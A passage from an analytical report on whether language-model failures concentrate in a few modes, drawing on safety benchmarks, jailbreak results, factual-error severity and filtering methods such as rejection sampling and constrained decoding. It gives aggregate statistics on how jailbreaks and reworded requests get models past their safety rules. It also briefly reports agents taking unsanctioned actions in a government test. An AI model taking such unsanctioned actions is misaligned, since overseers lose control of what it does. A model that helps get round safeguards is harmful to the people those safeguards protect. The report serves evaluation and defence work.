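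Some of the standard's rules could easily have been different. A response with medical, legal or financial advice passes if it includes a disclaimer and fails if it doesn't, whether or not the advice is correct. A character in a story may encourage a robbery, but the model may not do so in its own voice. Changing one of these rules would change the number of failures for the hazard it covers, and therefore every hazard's share of the total.

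Other benchmarks define harm more broadly. SORRY-Bench has 450 basic requests in 45 categories, one of which is religious proselytizing. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) quotes a request from this category for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. Many people would see no harm in such a post, but a model that writes it fails the test, as does a model that helps with a crime.

The judges also make mistakes, which *AILuminate* names as the largest source of error in its scores. MLCommons designed the evaluator to miss as few harmful responses as possible, so it often flags acceptable ones. These false alarms matter most for safe models. If a model gives 10 harmful responses to 1,000 prompts, and the evaluator flags all 10 along with 2% of the other 990, about 20 of the roughly 30 flagged responses will be false alarms. Ranking hazards by these flags would mostly show which hazards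 the evaluator wrongly flags most often.

AILuminate counts each failure under the hazard of its prompt. If a prompt asks for defamation and the response contains none but helps with another crime, the response still counts as a defamation failure. A single response can also break the rules for several hazards.

### Violations by hazard

The grades MLCommons publishes for named systems can't be used to calculate each hazard's share of harmful responses. The top grade, Excellent, requires that at most 0.1% of responses break the rules. Every other grade compares a system with a reference system, separately for each hazard, so a system can get the same grade for two hazards but fail at very different rates on them.

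Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) tested 39 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on a selection of AILuminate prompts. They then tested the models on versions of the same prompts that included known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safety rules. Their paper, *AILuminate Security*, reports the models' average rates of safe responses, and the table shows 100% minus those rates. We calculated the shares by assuming that every hazard had the same number of prompts, which is consistent with the published overall rates.

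| Hazard | Violation rate, ordinary prompts | Share of violations | Violation rate, jailbreaks | Share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 40.7% | 16.9% | 47.1% | 9.8% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 26.1% | 10.8% | 41.3% | 8.6% |
| Violent crimes | 24.8% | 10.3% | 44.2% | 9.2% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 22.7% | 9.4% | 40.9% | 8.5% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 20.1% | 8.3% | 43.6% | 9.1% |
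| Defamation | 18.2% | 7.6% | 41.5% | 8.7% |
| Sex-related crimes | 18.1% | 7.5% | 38.1% | 7.9% |
| Nonviolent crimes | 17.7% | 7.4% | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Specialized advice | 15.1% | 6.3% | 35.4% | 7.4% |
| Privacy | 14.9% | 6.2% | 36.2% | 7.6% |
| Intellectual property | 11.9% | 4.9% | 34.1% | 7.1% |
| Hate | 11.1% | 4.6% | 36.8% | 7.7% |

With ordinary prompts, the top three hazards account for 38% of violations, and it takes the top five to make up more than half. If violations were spread evenly across hazards, the top three would account for 25%. If they followed Zipf's law, as word frequencies and city sizes roughly do, the top three would account for 59%. With jailbreaks, the top three account for 28%, close to an even spread.

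Sexual content stands out, but the standard mainly bars pornography and erotic chat, which some services allow. Excluding sexual content makes little difference, because the top three of the other 11 hazards account for 37% of the remaining violations.

Goel and colleagues conclude that no small group of hazards is disproportionately responsible for the drop in safety under attack. The three most affected hazards account for 30% of the drop between the two tests. The violations themselves support a similar conclusion, at least for the average model. But the averages would still look even if each model failed mainly on three hazards and those hazards differed from model to model.

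The ranking of hazards also depends on the test. When the same researchers gave five models prompts that combined text and images, suicide and self-harm had the lowest violation rate of five hazards, at 6.8%, although it ranked second highest in the text test. Assuming each hazard had the same number of prompts, the top three accounted for 76% of violations, but the top three of five categories always account for at least 60%.

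*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) divides risks much more finely, into 45 categories and 314 subcategories, and reports how often 22 models refused risky requests. The models refused requests for hate speech most consistently, which fits the low violation rate for hate in the table. Requests involving automated decision-making and political persuasion were among those they refused least. Neither category is one of AILuminate's 12 hazards, so one benchmark can omit a category that ranks among the worst in another.

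Refusal rates also differ within categories. In the self-harm category, the models were generally less likely to refuse requests about cutting than requests about eating disorders or suicide. A fix for self-harm as a whole could therefore leave a specific weakness in place.

Like the error categories in other benchmarks, hazards don't match failure modes one to one. A model might fail on all 12 hazards for the same reason, such as treating users' stated purposes as true, or fail on one hazard for dozens of unrelated reasons. So we can't tell from the hazard counts how many harmful outputs the three most active filters would catch.

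The safest models again produce few failures to count. A system that just reached Excellent would have at most 12 violations in 12,000 responses. With 12 violations, the margin of error for any share of them near 50% is about 28 percentage points.

### Concentration in one model or a few runs

Harmful outputs can also be concentrated in particular models or in violations of particular rules. Mittal asked four models to state their own safety rules for each SORRY-Bench category, then gave them the 450 basic requests and 9,000 reworded versions. A response counted as a violation if it broke the model's stated rule. The last column of the table is an estimate from the published refusal rates.

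| Model | Categories it claimed always to refuse | Basic requests refused | Reworded requests refused | Violations of its own rules | Requests not refused, of 9,450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 67% | 23% | 1,879 | About 7,100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76% | 66% | 14% | 4,103 | About 7,900 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% | 56% | 19% | 6,783 | About 7,500 |
| o4-mini | 44% | 94% | 75% | 1,307 | About 2,300 |

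For each model, 64% to 87% of the violations were of one type, in which the model complied after claiming it would always refuse. This is limited evidence of concentration because there were only three types of violation, so the top three account for 100% by definition. The same harmful answer would also count as a different type if the model had claimed a more flexible rule beforehand.

Llama-3.3-70B accounted for 48% of the 14,072 violations but only about 30% of the requests that the models didn't refuse. GPT-4.1 let through nearly as many requests but had far fewer violations, mainly because its stated rules were flexible for most categories. The apparent concentration in one model therefore comes largely from how Mittal defined a violation.

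Business Standard reported in August 2026 that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body (*UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*). All 19 actions occurred in 10 runs, and one model took 17 of them.

Unsanctioned actions were clearly concentrated in a few runs and one model. But this doesn't show how many failure modes there were, since the 17 actions could be one repeated mistake or several different ones. Actions in the same run may also be connected, because an agent that breaks one rule may have to break others to finish what it started. That makes the sample closer to 10 independent observations than 19. With 10 observations, the margin of error for a share near 50% is about 31 percentage points.

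Finding the share of agents' harmful actions due to the three most common causes would require sorting the actions by cause and counting each cause only once per run. Otherwise, a rare mistake could look common because one long run repeated it many times.

### From test prompts to real use

A benchmark with equal numbers of prompts per hazard measures how often a model fails on each hazard, but not how often the failures occur in use. If q_h is the fraction of risky requests that concern hazard h, and r_h is the model's violation rate for that hazard, then the hazard's share of violations is

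q_h · r_h / Σ q_j · r_j

where the sum covers all the hazards. The next table applies this formula to Goel and colleagues' rates for ordinary prompts, using three invented mixes of requests.

| Mix of risky requests | Largest hazard | Its share of violations | Top-three share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all 12 hazards | Sexual content | 17% | 38% |
| Half about sexual content, the rest equal | Sexual content | 69% | 77% |
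| Half about hate, the rest equal | Hate | 35% | 54% |

Hate had the lowest violation rate of the 12 hazards, but it would be the largest source of violations if enough users asked for hateful content. The same model's harmful outputs can therefore be concentrated in a few hazards in one product and spread across many in another.

Records of real conversations could show how often people ask about each hazard. *AILuminate* reports that its benchmark doesn't use them because privacy rules and the nature of the prompts make this almost impossible. The paper compares the lengths of its prompts with those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but length doesn't show how common each hazard is.

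Even with suitable records, a classifier might flag a conversation in which the user asks for something harmful and the model refuses. A count of harmful outputs should therefore include only the model's replies. Someone would also need to check a sample of the flags in each category, because the classifier may be less accurate for some kinds of content.

Incident databases record harm that occurred or nearly occurred, but they differ widely in what they include. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes two. Human editors review each entry in the AI Incident Database, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025. The OECD's monitor collects incidents automatically from news reports in many languages. It recorded a peak of 435 in January 2026, and its six-month average was 326 a month, or about 3,900 a year.

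Neither total is a count of outputs, since one incident could involve a single response or thousands. The databases also cover all kinds of AI, not only language models, and depend on what journalists report. Stanford HAI notes that the AI Incident Database favours English-language media and prominent cases. Common harms that attract little attention may therefore be missing, so a ranking of incident types would be a poor guide to which failures a developer should fix first.

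### Users who change their requests

Unlike compiler errors, some harmful outputs come from users who try to get around filters. These users change their requests when one approach stops working, so the mix of requests depends partly on which ones the developer has blocked.

Suppose 60% of a model's harmful outputs answer one kind of request, and the developer blocks all of them. Harmful outputs fall by 60% if the users give up. But if users replace four in five of the blocked requests with others that succeed, the total falls by only 12%. The 60% share, though accurate for past use, then greatly overstates the benefit of the fix.

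In Mittal's results, rewording SORRY-Bench's requests lowered GPT-4.1's refusal rate from 67% to 23% and the other models' rates by 19 to 52 percentage points. These rewordings were fixed in advance, but a determined user could also learn from each refusal.

Part of the drop may be measurement error. The first stage of Mittal's classifier looks for refusal phrases and counts a substantial response as compliance if it contains none. Some of the reworded requests were in other languages, so the classifier may have missed refusals in those languages.

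Goel and colleagues' results suggest that attacks also change how violations are distributed across hazards. Sexual content, self-harm and violent crimes account for 38% of violations with ordinary prompts but 28% with jailbreaks, because violations in the other categories increase more. A developer who focused on these three hazards because of ordinary test results would therefore cover a smaller share of the violations that occur under attack.

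Real attackers could change the shares further. AILuminate's prompts imitate naive users and users with a basic knowledge of AI safety. According to *AILuminate*, an expert who adapted to a specific model would get substantially more harmful responses. Such a user would also focus on whichever weakness was easiest to exploit, so harmful outputs could be highly concentrated at any one time even if the model had many weaknesses.

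### Weighting failures by severity

Counting failures treats a rude remark and instructions for a weapon as equally important. To take severity into account, give each failure mode i an average harm sᵢ and let nᵢ be its number of failures. Its share of the total harm is then

nᵢ · sᵢ / Σ nⱼ · sⱼ

where the sum covers all the failure modes. Suppose 99 of 100 failures each have a harm of 1, and the last has a harm of 100. The single severe failure accounts for 100 of the 199 units of harm, or just over half. If the other 99 belong to three common failure modes, the top-three share is 99%, but blocking all three removes slightly less than half of the harm.

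In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) studied how factual errors vary in severity, from a slightly wrong date to an invented court case. These errors aren't necessarily harmful in the sense used here, but the results show how much we can miss by only counting errors. Wang gave 10,000 questions to each of 21 open-weight models and had other models score the answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (a major fabrication) in steps of 0.5.

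The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's errors per million questions, scaled up from a sample of about 4,000. The harm weights are invented to show how the result depends on them.

| Severity | Errors per million questions | Share of errors | Share of harm with weights 1, 2 and 3 | Share of harm with weights 1, 10 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or 1.0 | About 414,000 | 68% | 50% | 9% |
| 1.5 or 2.0 | About 168,000 | 28% | 41% | 37% |
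| 2.5 or higher | 25,000 | 4% | 9% | 54% |

The most severe 4% of errors account for 9% or 54% of the harm, depending on how much more weight severe errors get than mild ones. Severity scores only rank errors, so someone has to choose the weights. For example, a wrong date may matter little in casual conversation but a lot in a legal document.

The number of severe errors is also uncertain. In a check of 100 answers, a human rater agreed with only about 18% of the scores of 2.5 or higher. If the same were true of the 25,000 errors in the table, and the rest belonged in the middle group, the severe errors' share of the harm would fall from 54% to about 17% with the steeper weights.

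Models with similar error rates can differ in how often they make severe errors. Llama-3.1-8B answered 61% of the questions wrong, and Qwen3-Next-80B answered 59% wrong. But Llama made 9,750 errors with a severity of 3.0 or higher per million questions, about three times as many as Qwen's 3,252.

Wang mainly compares models by a slope b, borrowed from a formula for the frequency of earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b · m

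N(m) is the number of errors with severity of at least m, and a is a constant. A smaller b means the number of errors falls more slowly as severity rises.

The slope can be misleading. Wang's leading example compares two models with the same error rate, DeepSeek-V3.2 (slope 0.66) and Ministral-14B (slope 1.12). The slopes suggest that DeepSeek's errors are more often severe, but his table of event counts lists 4,261 errors per million questions at severity 3.0 or higher for DeepSeek and 4,260 for Ministral. In the full dataset, he fitted DeepSeek's slope to errors of severity 0.5 or higher and Ministral's to errors of severity 2.5 or higher, which may explain the contradiction.

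Wang also concludes from the slopes that larger models have a higher proportion of very severe errors, but the counts suggest the opposite. About 16% of Gemma-3-4B's errors had a severity of 3.0 or higher, compared with 0.9% of Gemma-3-27B's. The figures for the smallest models are less reliable because the second judge often failed to score their answers.

The types of error also vary with severity. Three human raters sorted errors from a sample of 519 answers into six types. Retrieval errors, in which a model gets an existing fact wrong, made up 71% of the mildest errors and 14% of the most severe. Fabrications made up 39% of the most severe errors and none of the mildest. Fixing retrieval errors would therefore prevent a much smaller share of severe errors than of mild ones.

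This change is partly a result of how the scale defines its two highest scores, 3.5 and 4.0, as fabrications. But the most severe group includes every score from 2.0 up, so the definition may not explain the whole change.

Retrieval errors, fabrications and exaggerations (which Wang calls amplification) made up 78% of errors in the sample. This figure overstates how concentrated ordinary errors are, since there were only six types of error. Wang also chose the sample to cover all levels of severity, so severe errors, and fabrications along with them, are probably more common in it than in normal output.

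Common mild errors poorly predicted the number of severe ones. Wang used each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors it would make on hard questions. For 17 of the 21 models, the prediction was less than two thirds of the actual number.

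## What happens when the commonest failures are blocked

Blocking 40% of a model's bad outputs usually lowers its failure rate by less than 40%, because the software has to replace each output it rejects and the replacement may be bad too. The benefit depends on how many bad outputs the filters catch and how often the model succeeds without them.

### Rejecting a draft and sampling again

The simplest way to replace a bad output is rejection sampling, which means discarding it and drawing another from the model. This leaves the relative chances of the acceptable outputs unchanged, so one that was twice as likely as another still is. But it wastes computation, since a model that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 100 drafts for each good output.

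Constrained adaptive rejection sampling (CARS), the method Parys and colleagues developed, reduces the waste by remembering which beginnings have failed. Their example is a model that should write sums such as 0+1+0, using only the digits 0 and 1 with a plus sign between them. Suppose it writes 0++, which no continuation can make valid. The software then does the following:

1. It stops the draft and bans the prefix 0++.
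2. It calculates how likely that prefix was. If the model gave each of the three tokens a probability of 45%, the answer is 0.45³, or about 9%.
3. It removes that 9% and lowers the chances of the tokens that lead to the banned prefix.
4. It starts a new draft with the adjusted probabilities.

The adjusted probability of token a after the text u is

P(a | u) · p_ua / p_u

where p_u is the chance that the model, continuing from u, avoids every banned prefix, and p_ua is the same chance once a has been added. In the example, p is 0.55 after 0+, because the model writes another plus sign 45% of the time. It is about 0.80 after 0 and 0.91 before the model has written anything. A second plus sign now has no chance of appearing after 0+, and every output that doesn't start with 0++ becomes 1/0.91, or 1.1, times as likely as before.

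CARS can also check the tokens the model could have written at each step and ban those that cannot lead to a valid output, such as a plus sign at the start. In the example, this removes more than 60% of the probability after one draft, instead of 9%. The version that Kim and colleagues outline for their filters bans only the prefix that triggered a filter.

Blocking failures can greatly reduce the number of drafts a model needs. To collect 100 molecules that fit a grammar, Llama3.1-8B needed an average of 793 drafts with plain rejection sampling, 220 when the software banned only prefixes that had failed, and 183 with CARS. For a set of XML test files, the first two methods didn't produce 100 valid files within 2,000 drafts, while CARS needed 440.

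These savings depend on failures being concentrated. According to Parys and colleagues, CARS works poorly when bad outputs are spread across many unlikely groups with different beginnings, because each ban then removes very little probability. It works well when a model often starts in the same wrong way. On one program-writing task, Llama3.1-8B assigned a 27.7% probability to one invalid opening command and 8.0% to another, so banning these two removed more than a third of the probability at once.

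A banned prefix is much narrower than a failure mode, though. Qwen2.5-7B can write torch.aten.softmax after many different opening lines, and each version is a separate prefix. The softmax filter detects the operator in every version, but the software bans the prefixes one at a time, which is presumably why the filter fired as often as 130 times.

### Predicting the gain for one prompt

If the filters never stop a good output, CARS samples from the model's original distribution with the flagged outputs removed. This makes it possible to predict the result for a single prompt. Let v be the share of outputs that are valid before filtering, and c the filters' catch share. The valid outputs all pass. The other 1 − v are bad, and the filters miss a fraction 1 − c of those. The share of accepted outputs that are valid is therefore

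v / (v + (1 − v)(1 − c))

Kim and colleagues don't give this formula, but their results provide a check on it. The MLIR task suits this test because the request is always the same. For Qwen2.5-14B, v is 27.5% and c is 84.8%, so the formula gives 0.275 / (0.275 + 0.725 × 0.152), or 71.4%, compared with a measured 71.0%. Such close agreement is partly luck, since the confidence interval for the catch share alone allows predictions from 64% to 80%.

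The model's top three filters alone would catch 40.0% of the bad functions (c = 40.0%). The formula predicts that the share of functions that fail to compile would fall from 72.5% to 61.3%, a relative reduction of only about 15%, because most of the replacements would also be bad.

The next table shows the predicted failure rate for three different shares of failures caught. The first, 37%, is the average share of failures that came from the three most common modes across the study's 25 pairs of model and task.

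| Failure rate before filtering | After, c = 37% | After, c = 50% | After, c = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 65% | 60% | 23% |
| 50% | 39% | 33% | 9% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

If a model fails 10% of the time, blocking half of its failures and generating replacements cuts the failure rate by nearly half, because most replacements are good. The cut is only a fifth for a model that fails 75% of the time, because more of the replacements also fail. Blocking common failures therefore works best for models that rarely fail, but Kim and colleagues had too few examples from those models to learn good filters.

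### Why the formula overstates gains over many prompts

The formula's predictions can be far too optimistic when v and c are averages over many prompts. The table compares them with the rates Kim and colleagues measured.

| Model and task | Test prompts | Valid before | Catch share | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, MLIR | 1 | 27.5% | 84.8% | 71.4% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SQL | 40 | 63.0% | 27.0% | 70.0% | 67.5% |
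| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SQL | 40 | 25.2% | 75.3% | 57.7% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TypeScript | 50 | 16.0% | 99.3% | 96.5% | 70.0% |

The likely reason is that some prompts are much harder than others. Suppose the model answers one prompt correctly 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and the filters catch 90% of the bad answers to each. The formula gives 91% for the easy prompt and 17% for the hard one, an average of 54%. But if we first average the original rates of 50% and 2% to get 26%, the formula gives 78%.

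The second calculation is wrong because it lets good answers to the easy prompt replace bad answers to the hard one, but in the actual test each prompt needs its own ten answers. When the catch share is the same for every prompt, the calculation from averages is too high whenever the prompts differ in difficulty, and it is never too low.

The effect can be severe even when filters catch almost every error. The TypeScript filters missed only 3 of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 420 invalid answers, or 0.7%. But on a prompt where one answer in a thousand is valid, that miss rate would let through about seven invalid answers for every valid one, so only about 12% of the accepted answers would compile.

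Confirming this explanation would require validity rates for each prompt. Other causes may also contribute, such as filters catching a smaller share of errors on the hard prompts or blocking some valid answers that the model rarely wrote before. Whatever the cause, even an accurate catch share from a pooled sample can be a misleading guide to how much filtering will help.

### Displaced errors

When filters remove the most common error, others become more frequent. In the earlier example of TypeScript written by Qwen2.5-1.5B, TS1005 syntax errors fell from 260 to 7 out of 500 answers, while TS2304 errors rose from 23 to 51.

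This looks as if the model replaced one mistake with another, but resampling alone would produce nearly the same result. Removing almost all the TS1005 answers removes about half of the model's output, so everything else should become about twice as common. If the filters had blocked nothing except TS1005 errors, we would expect about 47 answers with TS2304. The remaining difference, between 47 and 51, is small enough to be chance. (The estimate treats all the prompts as one pool, so it is rough.)

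In this kind of displacement, nothing adapts to the filter, unlike when users change their requests to get around it. Valid answers become more common by the same factor as the remaining errors, so on a single prompt, filters that stop only bad outputs cannot lower the model's validity rate.

Later filters are likely to help less, however, because the remaining errors become more scattered with each round. Suppose a model has 27 failure modes that don't overlap, and their sizes follow the word-frequency pattern mentioned earlier. The three most common account for 47% of the bad outputs. After a developer blocks those, the next three account for only 30% of what remains.

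Llama3.1-8B's TypeScript results may be an example. Filtering raised its compile rate well above the unfiltered level, but between some rounds the errors changed and the compile rate did not improve further. Kim and colleagues say it is unclear whether more rounds would help or only disperse the errors.

Errors can also move to places that the oracle doesn't check. With filters, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 29 of the 50 TypeScript problems at least once in ten attempts, up from 13 without them. (The study's main text gives the unfiltered number as 16, but that is probably the increase.) Each of the other models solved at most two more problems with filters than without, so many of their newly compiling programs must have been wrong or solved problems that the model could already solve.

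### The cost in tokens

Rejected drafts still take time to write. The table shows how many more tokens the models needed per accepted output with all three rounds of filters.

| Task | Extra tokens per output |
|---|---|
| Summaries, average | 26.5% |
| Molecules, average | 31.3% |
| MLIR, average | 60.5% |
| TypeScript, Qwen2.5-7B and 14B | About 80% |
| TypeScript, Llama3.1-8B | 400.2% |
| TypeScript, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 914.1% |

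Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 46.1 to 467.0 tokens per TypeScript answer, mainly because it makes so many mistakes. Some of the increase may also be because many of its unfiltered answers left the function empty, which takes fewer tokens than writing code in it.

The extra computation could still be worthwhile if the alternative is a larger model. Kim and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-1.5B with filters performs similarly to unfiltered Llama3.1-8B, which uses 167.7 tokens per answer. If computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters, the smaller model needs roughly half as much computation, even though it writes almost three times as many tokens.

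The number of tokens a rejection wastes also depends on where the mistake occurs. Llama3.1-8B often wrote a solution and then added an explanation that wasn't code, which made the answer invalid. The filter could reject the answer only after the model had written nearly all of it, so each rejection wasted far more tokens than one in the first line would have.

A few prompts can account for much of the increase in tokens. Qwen2.5-7B needed 73.8% more tokens for summaries, much more than the average for that task, because it kept generating the employee's name for a few of the dialogues. The worst of these, one dialogue out of 50, took 2,139 tokens per summary, compared with an average of 143.1 without filters, and accounts for about 38% of the model's extra tokens. A developer could limit the extra tokens by capping the number of retries, but some requests would then go unanswered.

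### Blocking tokens without starting again

Developers usually enforce rules written in advance through constrained decoding rather than rejection sampling. This takes less compute because the model continues from the same point instead of starting a new draft, but it changes which outputs the model is likely to produce.

For example, suppose a model starts 90% of its answers with A and 10% with B. Only 1% of the answers that start with A are valid, while all those that start with B are. Out of 1,000 answers, 9 valid ones would start with A and 100 with B, so A would start about 8% of the valid answers. Rejection sampling preserves this proportion. But if the software only blocks invalid tokens as they come up, 90% of the answers will still start with A, because A itself is permitted. Those answers will then continue in ways the model would otherwise rarely produce.

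Parys and colleagues measured the effect on database queries. Llama3.1-8B answered 57.8% of questions correctly with CARS, a form of rejection sampling, and 52.5% when the software blocked invalid tokens without starting again. Both methods enforced the same grammar, and CARS needed only 1.11 drafts per query. Blocking invalid tokens can therefore prevent every error the grammar covers and still produce worse answers than rejection sampling.

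### Type rules for code

A rule based on how a programming language works can cover many failure modes at once. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* describes software that checks, after each new piece of a TypeScript program, whether the program can still be completed with consistent types. In one example, the model has written a call to parseInt, a function that needs text, and has given it num, which is a number. The software searches for operations that could turn num into text. It allows .toString(), which does this, and blocks a comma, which would end the argument while it was still a number.

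The researchers tested six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP. They report that type rules reduced compile errors by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. Syntax rules alone could have prevented at most 9.0% and 4.8% of these errors, since most errors involved types. The main text gives slightly different reductions, 75.3% and 52.1%, which match the averages of the six models' results. Pooling the models' errors gives reductions of 68% and 53%, because some of the models with the most errors improved less.

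These figures may overstate the effect of the rules. The software doesn't support all of TypeScript, so the researchers first let each model write a program without the rules and applied them only if that program failed to compile. Part of the improvement could come from the second attempt alone. Comparing these results with a second attempt without the rules would show how much.

Many of the corrected programs also passed their tests, at least for the stronger models. Gemma 2 27B needed the type rules to get 26 HumanEval and MBPP programs to compile, and 17 of those passed, as did 15 of 21 for Qwen2.5-32B. Only about one in eight programs became correct when Nogueira and colleagues' models fixed a missing import, but the programming-contest problems in that study were probably harder, so the type rules may not explain the difference.

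The rules increased the typical time per program by 39.1% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. They seldom blocked a token, because the first one the model proposed was acceptable 99.4% of the time in a test with the smallest model. Writing the software was a larger burden than the added running time. It took more than 11,000 lines of Python and still covers only part of TypeScript. PALLA's filters are much shorter and don't require information about the type system, but each one detects only a narrow pattern.

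Some compile errors remained because the models didn't finish their programs. When the software stopped CodeLlama 34B from using a nonexistent operation called .sort on a number, the model used .toString instead and then kept adding operations until it ran out of time or space. Blocking the original mistake led to a different failure, an unfinished program in which every step obeyed the type rules.

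### A list of real packages

Invented package names are easier to prevent, because a list of every real name exists. When a model starts to write an installation command, the tool in *PackMonitor* allows only tokens that can form one of the 706,618 names on PyPI. If the model starts a name with "google", for example, it can use only an ending that makes a real name. The tool doesn't intervene elsewhere in the answer.

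The tool reduced the share of recommended packages that did not exist from between 3.3% and 8.4% to zero across five open models, and answers took 7% to 28% longer. Adding relevant package names to the prompt or asking the model to check its own answer was less reliable. Doing both reduced CodeLlama's share of nonexistent packages from 6.3% to 1.3%, but also reduced the number of packages it recommended from 1,004 to 231.

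The result of zero invented names follows from the design, since the researchers used the same list to block names and to define which ones were real. The result shows that the tool works as intended, but not that the models recommended the right packages. If a model was going to invent a name, the tool makes it complete a real one, which may have nothing to do with the task. *PackMonitor* acknowledges that a valid package can still be unsuitable, but doesn't report how often this happened.

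Updating the list also creates a security problem. Once an attacker has registered an invented name, a refreshed copy of PyPI's list will include it. The tool would then allow the malicious package it was meant to block. A reviewed list would be safer but would also exclude many harmless packages.

The tool covers only commands that begin with `pip install`. A model can still put an invented package name in a requirements file, so a developer would need to monitor those files too.

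### Forbidden words

In the game of Taboo, a player has to describe a word without using several related words on the card. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) used the game to directly compare ways to enforce a block list. They gave 194 Italian cards to two open models, Gemma-3-4b and gpt-oss-20b, and tested gpt-oss-20b both with and without written reasoning before its answer.

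Without any restriction, Gemma followed the rules on 34.0% of cards. The table shows the results for three ways of enforcing them.

| Method | Gemma-3-4b | gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the forbidden words in the prompt | 91.2% | 97.4% | 72.2% |
| Ban matching tokens from the start | 98.5% | 92.3% | 82.5% |
| Wait for a forbidden word, then back up and replace it | 96.4% | 87.1% | 82.0% |

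A fourth method changed the model's internal activity to steer it away from the forbidden words. The researchers tried this only on Gemma, which then followed the rules on 55.7% of cards.

Banning tokens from the start can block many harmless words. One card's forbidden phrase was "per la miseria", an exclamation that includes the common Italian words for "for" and "the". The software treated each word as forbidden and banned 2,171 tokens, including ordinary prepositions and unrelated words that began with the same letters. Checking each word only after the model has completed it avoids many of these errors, but it can take longer because the software has to go back whenever it finds a forbidden word.

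The models' descriptions may also have been more useful under either kind of blocking. People guessed the word from 38% of the descriptions written with blocking, compared with 23% of those written with prompting alone. But the eight participants made only about 160 guesses across all the methods, so the difference could be due to chance.

With reasoning, gpt-oss-20b did worse under both kinds of blocking than with a simple instruction. It no longer used the forbidden words, but it more often gave away the answer by using the word it was supposed to describe. This error accounted for nearly all of both models' remaining failures under blocking. Candussio and colleagues had deliberately left the answer out of the instructions about which words to avoid, to see how often the models would use it. Adding it to the block list would presumably have prevented most of these failures.

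## Targeted fixes or broad safety training

A developer who wants fewer bad outputs can fix the most common failure modes or train the model to behave better in general. Targeted fixes prevent most failures of a few kinds but leave the other kinds as common as before. Broad safety training should reduce every kind, though it probably won't eliminate any of them.

To compare the two, let p be the targeted modes' share of the total harm, s the fixes' success rate, and b the fraction of all harm that broad training removes. Targeting does better when

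p · s > b

Suppose targeted fixes work 95% of the time. If the top three failure modes cause 40% of the harm, fixing them cuts total harm by 0.95 × 40%, or 38%. If they cause 75%, the cut is 71%. A broad method that halves all failures would reduce harm more than the targeted fixes in the first case but less in the second. The two approaches are equal when the top three modes cause 0.5/0.95, or about 53%, of the harm. If all failures are equally harmful, the top three modes' share of harm equals their share of failures, which exceeds 53% in only 4 of the 25 model-task pairs that Kim and colleagues studied.

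The success rate, s, should count only outputs that are acceptable as a whole, not every output in which the targeted error is fixed. Nogueira and colleagues' models usually fixed a missing import after feedback, but only 12% of those programs then passed their tests. With s at 12%, even if the targeted error accounted for 75% of failures, fixing it would reduce failures by only 9%.

### Why no list of fixes covers everything

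Arbuzov and colleagues argue for targeting, but only within a fixed deployment. For open-ended use, they argue that no finite list of fixes is enough. In their terms, a fix covers a failure mode if it brings the mode's remaining error below a chosen tolerance. The argument has four steps:

1. Assume that open-ended use produces an endless sequence of failures, and that any finite list of fixes that covers the earlier ones misses the next.
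2. Suppose that some finite list covers every failure.
3. This list covers all the failures up to any point in the sequence, so by the assumption it misses the next one.
4. That contradicts step 2, so no such list exists.

Taken literally, the assumption in step 1 is too strong, because a developer could add a fix for the new failure to the old list, and the longer list would still be finite and would cover both the old failures and the new one. But the conclusion also follows from the more plausible assumption that new failure modes never run out and each fix covers only a limited number of them. Any finite list of fixes must then miss some.

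We can infer little from the result about what share of failures a finite list of fixes would leave. Suppose the most common mode causes half of all failures, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on forever. No finite list would cover every mode, but fixing the ten most common would remove 99.9% of the failures. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that the uncovered modes in their result could be extremely rare even when combined.

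### How many fixes a deployment needs

In a fixed deployment, Arbuzov and colleagues expect tens of fixes to cover most failures. They estimate the number with a formula for errors at "hard" decisions, the points in an output where the model is most likely to go wrong:

m ≥ C^(1 − ε/e)

Here m is the number of fixes, C the number of failure modes, e the current error rate at hard decisions, and ε the target rate. Each fix removes one mode completely, starting with the most common.

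The formula comes from their earlier estimate that the m most common modes account for ln m / ln C of the errors. Halving the errors requires a share of at least one half, so m must be at least the square root of C. The table applies the formula to deployments with different numbers of modes.

| Failure modes | Fixes to halve errors | Fixes to cut errors by 75% | Fixes to cut errors by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
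| 8 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 17 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| 50 | 8 | 19 | 34 |
| 100 | 10 | 32 | 64 |

With 17 failure modes, the number in ErrorAtlas, three fixes would remove only 39% of errors. The formula therefore supports the claim that tens of fixes can remove many errors, but not that the first few will remove most of them.

The estimate fits the five largest ErrorAtlas categories about as well as the top three. It puts the five categories' share of errors at 57%, compared with an actual 54%. Arbuzov and colleagues use it only for two or more fixes, because ln 1 is zero and the estimate doesn't work for a single fix.

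If fixes fail 5% of the time, halving the errors in 17 modes would still take 5 fixes, but a 90% cut would take 15 instead of 13.

Long outputs are even harder to get right, because one mistake can spoil the whole output. If an output has 20 hard decisions, each with a 10% chance of error, and the model makes no other mistakes, the output is correct only 12% of the time. Halving the per-decision error rate raises this to 36%, and cutting it by 90% raises it to 82%. Under the formula, all 17 modes must be fixed for 99% of outputs to be correct.

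Arbuzov and colleagues also suggest planning for about 50 fixes per deployment. They describe this number as a rule of thumb, not a result of the formula.

### What each fix leaves behind

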